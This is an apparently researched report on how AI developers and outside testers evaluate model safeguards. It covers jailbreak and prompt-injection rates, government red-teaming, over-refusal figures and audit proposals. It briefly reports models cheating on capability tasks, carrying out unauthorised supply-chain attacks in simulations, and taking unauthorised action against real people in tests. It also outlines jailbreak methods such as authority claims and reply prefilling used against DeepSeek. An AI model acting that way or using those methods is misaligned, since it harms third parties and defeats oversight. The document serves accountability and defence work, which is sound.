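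SpaceXAI reports no error rates for the filters alone. In the company's internal tests, Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology and chemistry requests. In HackerBench, the company's cybersecurity test, Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless tasks and complied with 6.9% of the dual-use requests. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7% of the dual-use requests. But SpaceXAI wrote HackerBench and decided which dual-use requests a model should refuse, and OpenAI may allow some of them on purpose. SpaceXAI also does not report the number of requests in each test.

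### Grok's attack scores over a year

xAI changed its tests between cards. AgentHarm asks an AI agent to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, and AgentDojo tries to hijack an agent with hostile instructions. The April figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent tasks not refused (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% | No score |
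| Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% | No score |
| Successful jailbreaks in chat, xAI's own sets | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0.04% |

Prompt injection succeeded about 16 times as often against Grok 4.20 as against Grok 4. Part of the difference may come from the test set-up, since xAI credits Grok 4's result to its mitigations and doesn't say whether Grok 4.20 had the same ones. A reader could easily miss the change because the Grok 4.20 card compares the two models on dishonesty, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, but not on jailbreaks or prompt injection.

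xAI is more open about a related weakness. It found that Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of tests in which the system prompt encouraged it, up from 20% for Grok 4.1, and it attributes this to the model's better instruction-following.

The missing prompt injection score for Grok 4.6 is a serious gap because SpaceXAI made the model the default in its coding agent and Office add-ins, where it will often read documents written by strangers.

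The jailbreak results for Grok 4.6 are also mixed. On SpaceXAI's standard set, the success rate fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04%, but on StrongREJECT, a public test, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Attacks over many turns succeeded 1.0% of the time. SpaceXAI doesn't state how many attempts the attacker had in any of these tests.

These numbers may already be out of date. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), dated 21 September, announces "an entirely new safeguard stack" and calls the model the company's strongest yet on jailbreak resistance, but gives no jailbreak rate. It reports that Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky dual-use cyber prompts, down from 6.9%, but the new figure comes from a newer version of HackerBench, which could account for part of the improvement.

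### Outside tests of Grok

xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 so that they could attack its refusals, but in the card it neither names them nor reports what they found. The evaluators of Grok 4.6 that SpaceXAI mentions in its cybersecurity chapter received an unrestricted version to measure its hacking ability, so their work is no evidence about the safeguards.

Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service. On its catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns customers that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than other models Microsoft had evaluated. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful chat requests, with or without a jailbreak.

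LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Grok 4.6 on tasks that resemble ordinary research. In 46 of them, the hazard is hidden, for example in a mislabelled data file. SpaceXAI reports that Grok refused 59.2% of these and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks, and that no other model scored above 50% on both. Grok scored higher, at 100%, on SpaceXAI's own biology requests, probably because a hazard is much easier to recognise in a question than in a data file.

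LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model rather than from filters, while the other models relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. Relying on the model may be an advantage, because a model that has inspected the files has more information than a filter that has processed only the request. But little else would then stop a jailbreak that works on the model.

The version that LatchBio praised was also significantly better than the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested. SpaceXAI had evidently changed the model's behaviour without changing its name, so customers can't assume that figures for "Grok 4.6" apply to the version they are using.

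### Thresholds that xAI doesn't state

In its current framework, in effect since 30 June, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. It says it will use refusal training, system prompts, and classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics "as appropriate", and reserves the right to change these safeguards. It will carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and document the results, but it doesn't promise to publish them.

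The framework (FAIF) refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them. SpaceXAI nevertheless concludes in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scores "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work with viruses. Human experts scored about 22%. Without a figure for the threshold, readers can't check whether 67.4% is below it.

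Meta reached the opposite conclusion about a model with similar scores. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 52.0% on the same virology test and 89.0% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge, on which Grok 4.6 scored 90.0%. Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological abilities "high risk" before mitigation. A label such as "below threshold" depends heavily on who sets the threshold, although the companies may also have run the tests differently, and Meta considered other evidence too.

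xAI also changed its description of what Grok should refuse. In the previous framework, xAI (2025) said it trained models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm. The new wording covers intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Read literally, that includes much legitimate virology and security work, which SpaceXAI says in the Grok 4.6 card that it wants to preserve.

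### Meta's reports on Muse Spark

Meta discloses considerably more. Its Advanced AI Scaling Framework classifies a model as "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe the framework describes. Meta may release such a model once protections have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". When it updated the framework, Meta promised reports explaining its release decisions and where its evaluations fell short.

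Meta reported in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) that it could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons before mitigation. It concluded that its safeguards reduced both risks enough for release. Meta says it withholds the full list of safeguards because publishing it would weaken them. It describes them in general terms as consistent refusals, ways to deter persistent misuse, and analysis of users' activity over long periods.

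Meta's labels make it easier to tell what it tested. "Muse Spark 1.1" means the model without the surrounding safeguards, "Muse Spark 1.1 System" means the deployed product, and "Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful" is a version without refusal training. Meta also reports both kinds of error for one private set of cybersecurity requests:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
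|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6% | 0.1% |

Muse Spark blocked far more misuse than its competitors, but it refused harmless requests at least two and a half times as often as they did. As with HackerBench, the model that did best on harmful requests came from the company that wrote the test.

Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% of harmful requests on SecureBio's BioTIER test, compared with 82.9% for Astra with its safeguards on. Meta's summary doesn't include a refusal rate for BioTIER's harmless requests, so Muse Spark might simply refuse more biology requests of every kind.

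Muse Spark 1.1 was also much harder to attack than its predecessor. The attack success rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5% on a version of StrongREJECT, and from 11.9% to 0.7% for prompt injection on AgentDojo. Meta had released the earlier model after concluding in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that the remaining catastrophic risks were acceptable. That conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with a 25.2% success rate, because StrongREJECT covers harmful requests in general and Meta tested the model without its outer safeguards. But readers can infer little about everyday misuse from a judgment about catastrophic risk.

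Both AgentDojo figures are for a single attempt. Meta also warns companies that build on its API to add their own protections, such as strict limits on which tools an agent may use. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a stronger series of models in October, so the July results describe the previous generation.

### Why downloadable weights change what a card can promise

Meta used to let anyone download its Llama models. *Life After Llama*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Meta's switch to a closed model with Muse Spark. Many other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China, still publish weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

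Most of the safeguards in the earlier sections stop working once someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. They can leave out the content filters, and the developer has no account to close and no record of conversations to review. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but further training on examples of compliant answers can remove it. Developers themselves make comparable versions, such as Meta's "Helpful" variant, to measure what a model can do.

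Suppose the library downloads a model for its chatbot and installs a filter that blocks spoilers. The library can test the model with the filter and publish the result. But a reader who downloads the same model at home runs it without the library's filter, and might be able to retrain it over a weekend to reveal every ending it knows.

The safety results in a downloadable model's card therefore apply only to the model as the developer released it. The figures most relevant to its misuse are the kind that developers of closed models report as "before mitigation", because they describe the model without safeguards, which is what a determined user will have. A developer could also retrain its own model to remove the refusals and report how much work that took.

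METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and none of the four Chinese developers is among them. The list covers only frameworks, so it doesn't show what the four disclose about safeguards in model cards, technical reports or Chinese-language documents.

### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The best evidence on one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes from outside researchers. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tried to get the model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused all the harmful requests when they were sent undisguised. The researchers then tried three kinds of jailbreak.

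| Attack | Attacker's time | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model | About 15 minutes | User's message | 100% |
| Claiming special authority | About 45 minutes | User's message and system prompt | 99.6% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | About 150 minutes | User's message, system prompt and start of the reply | 99.6% |

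Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across all domains. The drop from 100% refusals to almost none is a good reason to distrust any model card that reports only how a model responds to plain requests.

Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests or explain how they graded the answers, and a lenient grader might have counted some useless answers as successes. But they found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Under OpenAI's severity rule, such a jailbreak would be among the most serious.

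The researchers ran every attack through DeepSeek's official API and didn't need the weights. The attacks therefore showed a failure of DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could have used content filters or blocked a jailbreak already circulating on social media. FAR.AI's much higher cost estimates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a hosted service can be far harder to break.

DeepSeek can still fix its API, but not the copies of the model that people have already downloaded. A hosted service can stop customers from writing the start of the model's reply, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can always do so. They could also retrain the model instead of using a jailbreak.

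### The case for releasing weights

Supporters of open release regard the developer's loss of control as a benefit. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, whereas customers of Fable 5 lost access in June because of a government directive. Anthropic also briefly planned to secretly weaken Fable for users whose work it disliked, which a developer can't do to a model that users have downloaded.

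They also argue that openness helps safety. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model's activations, which they need to build and test probes like Google DeepMind's. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas SpaceXAI changed Grok 4.6 within weeks. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard lets small organisations run a content filter they could not have built.

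Supporters of releasing weights say the risk of misuse should be judged by how much a release adds to what people can already get from textbooks, search engines and other models. If equally capable weights are already public, another release may add very little. This argument is strong for models well behind the frontier, but it gets weaker as downloadable models catch up, and it can't justify the first release at a new level of ability. It also depends on the developer measuring that ability honestly, with the model's refusals removed.

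Under Meta's framework, a developer could test whether a model is safe to release for download by assessing its abilities without safeguards. If those abilities are "moderate or lower", the model would pose little catastrophic risk even if users removed every safeguard. Muse Spark 1.1 would fail this test because Meta approved its release based on protections that would not hold if users could download the model.

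## What outsiders have been able to check

Meta's decision to release Muse Spark 1.1 depends on protections that Meta describes only in general terms, so customers have to trust that they work. Outsiders have tested the safeguards of several large developers, but the developer usually keeps some control over the test. It may choose the methods, limit what the testers can see, or write the only public account of what they found. A check counts as independent verification only if the developer does none of these things.

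The table lists five kinds of check, starting with the kind that the developer controls most.

| Kind of check | Example | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired testers, summarised by the developer | Four private firms on GPT-6 Astra | Outsiders attacked the system | That the summary includes every serious finding |
| Outside tester with its own report | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | What the tester found and how far it trusts the result | Anything that depends on material the developer withheld |
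| Government institute with early access | UK AI Security Institute on Claude Fable 5 | How quickly experts can break the system | How long a criminal without their access would need |
| Test of the public product | FAR.AI on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | An attack works on what customers use | Which layer failed, or that no other attack exists |
| Full audit | Proposed in January 2026 | Whether a developer's claims match its internal records | That nobody will invent a new attack |

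### Hired testers and testers who publish their own reports

The four private firms that attacked Astra submitted their attempts to OpenAI so that its staff could reproduce and fix any weaknesses. OpenAI judged jailbreaks by its own severity criteria and reported the outcome in one sentence. Readers can be fairly sure the firms attacked the system, since fabricating the tests could breach California's ban on misleading statements. But readers can't tell whether any firm disagreed with the criteria.

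METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret because METR published its own report, so readers can separate its finding from OpenAI's more flattering explanation. METR tried to measure the length of software tasks the model could complete, but caught the model cheating so often that it didn't consider the result robust. OpenAI links to the report, labels its own paragraph as a summary, and adds that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence.

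Even so, METR relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had reported to it when it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR was testing the model's abilities, so its report provides no evidence about the content filters.

The terms of outside assessments are usually private. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers tend to grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and that they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

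### What government testers found in 2025

Two government bodies have had much deeper access than most outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI systems since November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. Both test OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems under voluntary agreements.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had given government testers unreleased versions of their safeguards, models without the usual refusals, and internal policies on what to block. OpenAI also let the UK testers read its monitoring models' reasoning and exempted them from account bans. Anthropic gave the government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores. Ordinary attackers don't have these advantages, so a government tester's success doesn't mean that a criminal would succeed as quickly.

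OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) covers tests of its biological safeguards from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. The UK institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and found universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system. It also found configuration errors in the product that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed those errors, because the material never reached the filter.

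CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. It found two, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could use the combination to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Developers rarely publish repair times, but this one is for conventional software flaws and gives little indication of how long a filter takes to repair.

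Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the kinds of attack that got past early versions of the company's constitutional classifiers, including prompt injection, disguised text and harmful requests split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published the post. The post doesn't state how many jailbreaks the testers found or how long they took.

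The testers themselves published very little about the tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanks both companies for their access, gives no results and refers readers to the companies' posts.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It did not name the systems. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

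The report compares biological safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke one in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the other took more than seven hours and needed a new method. One test of each is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If both systems were equally hard to break and every minute of work had the same chance of success, the second test would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time.

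Protection varied greatly by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team, said jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute suggests this is because some filters cover only one subject, and because subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate users. It also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

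More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

The institute and OpenAI emphasise different parts of this work. OpenAI says the institute judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI adds that, by the end, building a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. This is compatible with the institute's finding that attacks succeeded against every system, and it implies that universal attacks on OpenAI's system were still possible. But OpenAI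 presents the work as a story of improvement, so a casual reader could miss that such attacks were still possible.

The companies named their products but didn't report the time taken. The institute reported times without naming the products, so readers can't tell from either account how long GPT-5's biological safeguards lasted.

### Government tests in 2026

More recent results name the product and the time, though some reached the public through the press.

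| System | Time taken by the UK institute | Result | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, May 2026 | About 6 hours | Hacking tips | Press feature |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A few hours | Malicious answers to single questions | Post by the head of its red team |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Two more days | Sometimes, several steps of a malicious task | Same post |
| GPT-5.6 | Hours, for some attacks | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI's system card |

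The ChatGPT result comes from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted. "Hacking tips" could mean anything from textbook advice to a working exploit, so the six-hour figure is hard to compare with the other times.

The Fable 5 result is more precise. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a post by Xander Davies from 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model, reporting "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found one. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's would not learn that government testers had obtained malicious answers within hours and thought they were getting closer. Anthropic's cyber filters are meant to hold for several days. The institute got partial help from Fable sooner than that, so whether the filters met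 that aim depends on whether partial help counts as a failure.

OpenAI's filters did worse. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card that the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as developing exploits, and they did not seem to reduce the model's ability on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that the institute reported before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

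OpenAI most wants to prevent these attacks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company aims to make universal jailbreaks slow to find. The institute sometimes found them within hours, though its testers are far more skilled than most criminals.

To its credit, OpenAI published a result that reflects badly on its safeguards. But its account of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra covers tests by its own staff, SecureBio and the four private firms, and includes no government results. Readers can't tell whether the UK institute didn't attack Astra's safeguards, attacked them and found nothing, or found something that OpenAI left out. The claim that the private firms found no severe jailbreak would be much more persuasive alongside a result from the team that broke the previous generation's safeguards every time.

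The UK AI Security Institute did test Astra in another way. Its *Updates on AISI's work* includes a post from 28 September on simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported that month that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries. Both findings concern the model's own conduct, not its filters. Both may be correct, because the tests differ. But customers would not have heard the less favourable one if the institute could publish only through OpenAI.

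Most of the institute's other posts in 2026 are about what models can do or how they behave. The ones on safeguards include a February post about an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. In May, the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

CAISI has also expanded its testing. The security news site teiss reports that OpenAI was working with CAISI on GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for defensive security work. Microsoft agreed to help build shared datasets for assessing advanced models but didn't specify which of its models CAISI would test.

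Government testing also has limits. Institutes in different countries use different methods, according to the business magazine Raconteur, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of a common standard between the UK and the US. The Decoder reports that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around AI safeguards at a two-day event run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in October 2024. The results were never published, reportedly for political reasons.

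### The jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension

The US government's most drastic response to a reported weakness in a model's safeguards is one of the hardest to assess. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by turning both models off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that, according to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's help with tasks such as finding software flaws.

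It isn't certain whose jailbreak prompted the directive. SiliconANGLE mentions the UK institute's result as a possible cause, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report that a jailbreak report from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The legal journal Just Security wrote that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and reported Anthropic's view that the vulnerabilities were minor and common to other AI models.

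That defence is weaker than it may appear, because a method that works on several models is more dangerous on the most capable one, which gives the attacker better help. But if other models could already give the same help, suspending Fable would have achieved little. The public can't decide between these views without knowing what the jailbroken Fable did, and neither side has shown that.

The Commerce Department terminated the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks government policy. No reasons were published, so the reversal could mean that Anthropic repaired a real weakness, that officials decided they had overreacted, or that the two sides reached some other agreement.

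### Breaks found in products on sale

Anyone with an account can attack a product on the market. The developer doesn't choose the tester or approve the findings, and the test covers the combination of model, filters and settings that customers receive. FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek's official API, for example, tested that combination.

A failed test of this kind is much less informative than a successful one. The tester may have lacked skill, or the developer may have moved the account to stricter filters partway through. The tester also usually can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked an attempt, and can't learn whether the developer noticed the attack and would have closed the account. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, which might encourage more people to run such tests.

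Successful attacks are hard to interpret without evidence. Pliny the Liberator's screenshots, for example, gave outsiders little basis for judging whether Fable 5 had meaningfully helped an attacker. A claim that testers had broken Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes is weaker still, because it appeared without evidence. The UK institute's 10-minute result makes such a time plausible, but nobody can use the claim to judge Google's safeguards without knowing what the testers asked for and what they received.

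Responsible testers have difficulty publishing full transcripts, which could teach others the attack or contain dangerous instructions. The New York Times watched the UK team use a program to send an AI tool thousands of questions and prompts until the tool gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. The paper agreed to withhold the tool's name for safety reasons, according to its explanation printed in The Star, so readers learn that such an attack can work but can't hold any developer responsible for it.

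Testers could publish much more without helping attackers. They could give the model's version, the date, the number of requests and successes, and the rule for grading answers, then show the transcripts privately to the developer and another research group.

### Scorecards that compare developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for the three areas most relevant to safeguards.

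| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Three of the Future of Life Institute's six indicators for risk assessment concern outside testing: independent review of a company's evaluations, external tests before release, and bug bounties. The institute says OpenAI leads in this area, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers, although the top three companies have the same letter grade. The institute also criticises the leading companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and "genuinely independent audits".

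The experts assessed documents and did not attack the products, so the grades don't measure how well filters work. A company with mediocre filters and excellent disclosure could outscore one with excellent filters and mediocre disclosure. Each expert also chose how much weight to give the indicators, some of which have little to do with misuse, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The experts considered Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as one of several attempts to address existential risk, and judged these attempts "entirely inadequate". They were judging whether such measures could prevent the worst outcomes from future AI, which is a much harder task than stopping today's users from getting help with a weapon.

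The evidence also predates the newest products. Fable 5 came out six days after the institute stopped collecting it, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed in the autumn.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, reports tests that the company ran on models from many developers, so it can support direct comparisons that the developers' own cards can't. But Gray Swan also works for companies whose models it compares. It organised Anthropic's jailbreak competitions, and OpenAI describes its prompt injection results for Astra as a collaboration with Gray Swan.

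Gray Swan's work with several developers gives it a commercial reason not to embarrass its customers. Those developers may also know its style of attack better than others do, and could score higher for that reason alone. These concerns don't make Gray Swan's results wrong. Its experience with developers probably improves its attacks, and its benchmark gave Astra a noticeably worse score than OpenAI's internal test did. Gray Swan could reduce both concerns by stating beside each score whether the developer is a customer and whether it had seen similar attacks before.

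### Whether outside checks are enough

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards stop people from using them. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra and Meta's high-risk rating for Muse Spark show that leading developers now depend on the second argument. Critics object that outsiders can't properly assess those safeguards. A researcher can attack a filter through an ordinary account, but can't see whether it covers every product, how often it misses harmful requests in real traffic, or how quickly the company bans people who keep trying.

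Brundage and colleagues argue that the public has good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has worked out in other industries. They also think more disclosure alone can't solve the problem, because some details are legitimately secret and others need an expert to interpret.

Developers reply that they already give capable outsiders internal access. Anthropic says long collaborations with government testers find complex flaws that a single evaluation would miss, and that its public bounties bring in a wide range of other attacks. OpenAI similarly argues for giving trusted testers more access than customers get, but it publishes only summaries of its internal safeguards reports.

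The 2025 tests support the developers' claim that this work improves safeguards, since both companies made substantial repairs because of it. The tests are a less convincing answer to the critics, who want to know how good the safeguards are now, because the vulnerability reports are private and outsiders such as hospitals and legislators never see them.

People also disagree about what safeguards need to achieve. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't expect them to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and some developers will protect their models badly. It argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can still delay widespread misuse and give society time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard that experts break in seven hours may be worth having, but its value depends on how long it holds up against likely attackers, and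 the public is rarely told that.

### The proposal for full audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors inspect confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as accountants do for company finances. An auditor would check whether an AI company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. Anthropic's annual outside check of whether it followed its own procedures is much narrower.

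The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | Best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
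| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose the library announces that its six students found no way to make its chatbot reveal an ending. At the lowest level, an auditor might try the chatbot and read the library's summary of the students' work. At the next level, the auditor might interview the students, read their transcripts, and check that the version they attacked is the one now running in every branch. At the highest level, the auditor would have to be able to tell whether the librarians had deleted an embarrassing transcript.

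A level 2 audit could settle several uncertainties about Astra. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could establish whether the UK institute attacked Astra's safeguards, and whether any of the four private firms found a jailbreak that narrowly missed the criteria. The auditor could publish a conclusion without describing any attacks.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge many of the problems with audits. There are too few qualified auditors, and a rapid expansion could lower quality until audits become "a checkbox exercise". Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a developer that pays them, so the proposal recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and experiments with other ways to pay auditors. It also calls for a body to supervise them. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI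 systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain business if developers adopted it. That is a reason to examine the details closely, though people with relevant experience would be hard to find elsewhere.

Giving outsiders deep access also carries risks. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cybersecurity tests. A later post examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute has since changed the security of its testing environment. A developer could fairly ask private auditors to show that they can contain a powerful model before giving them one with the safeguards removed.

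An audit can also go out of date within days, since developers retrain filters and switch fallback models without renaming the product. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under this proposal, a June audit of Fable 5's biology filter would have lapsed when Anthropic retrained the filter in August. Automated checks would run between full audits, and a new release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review.
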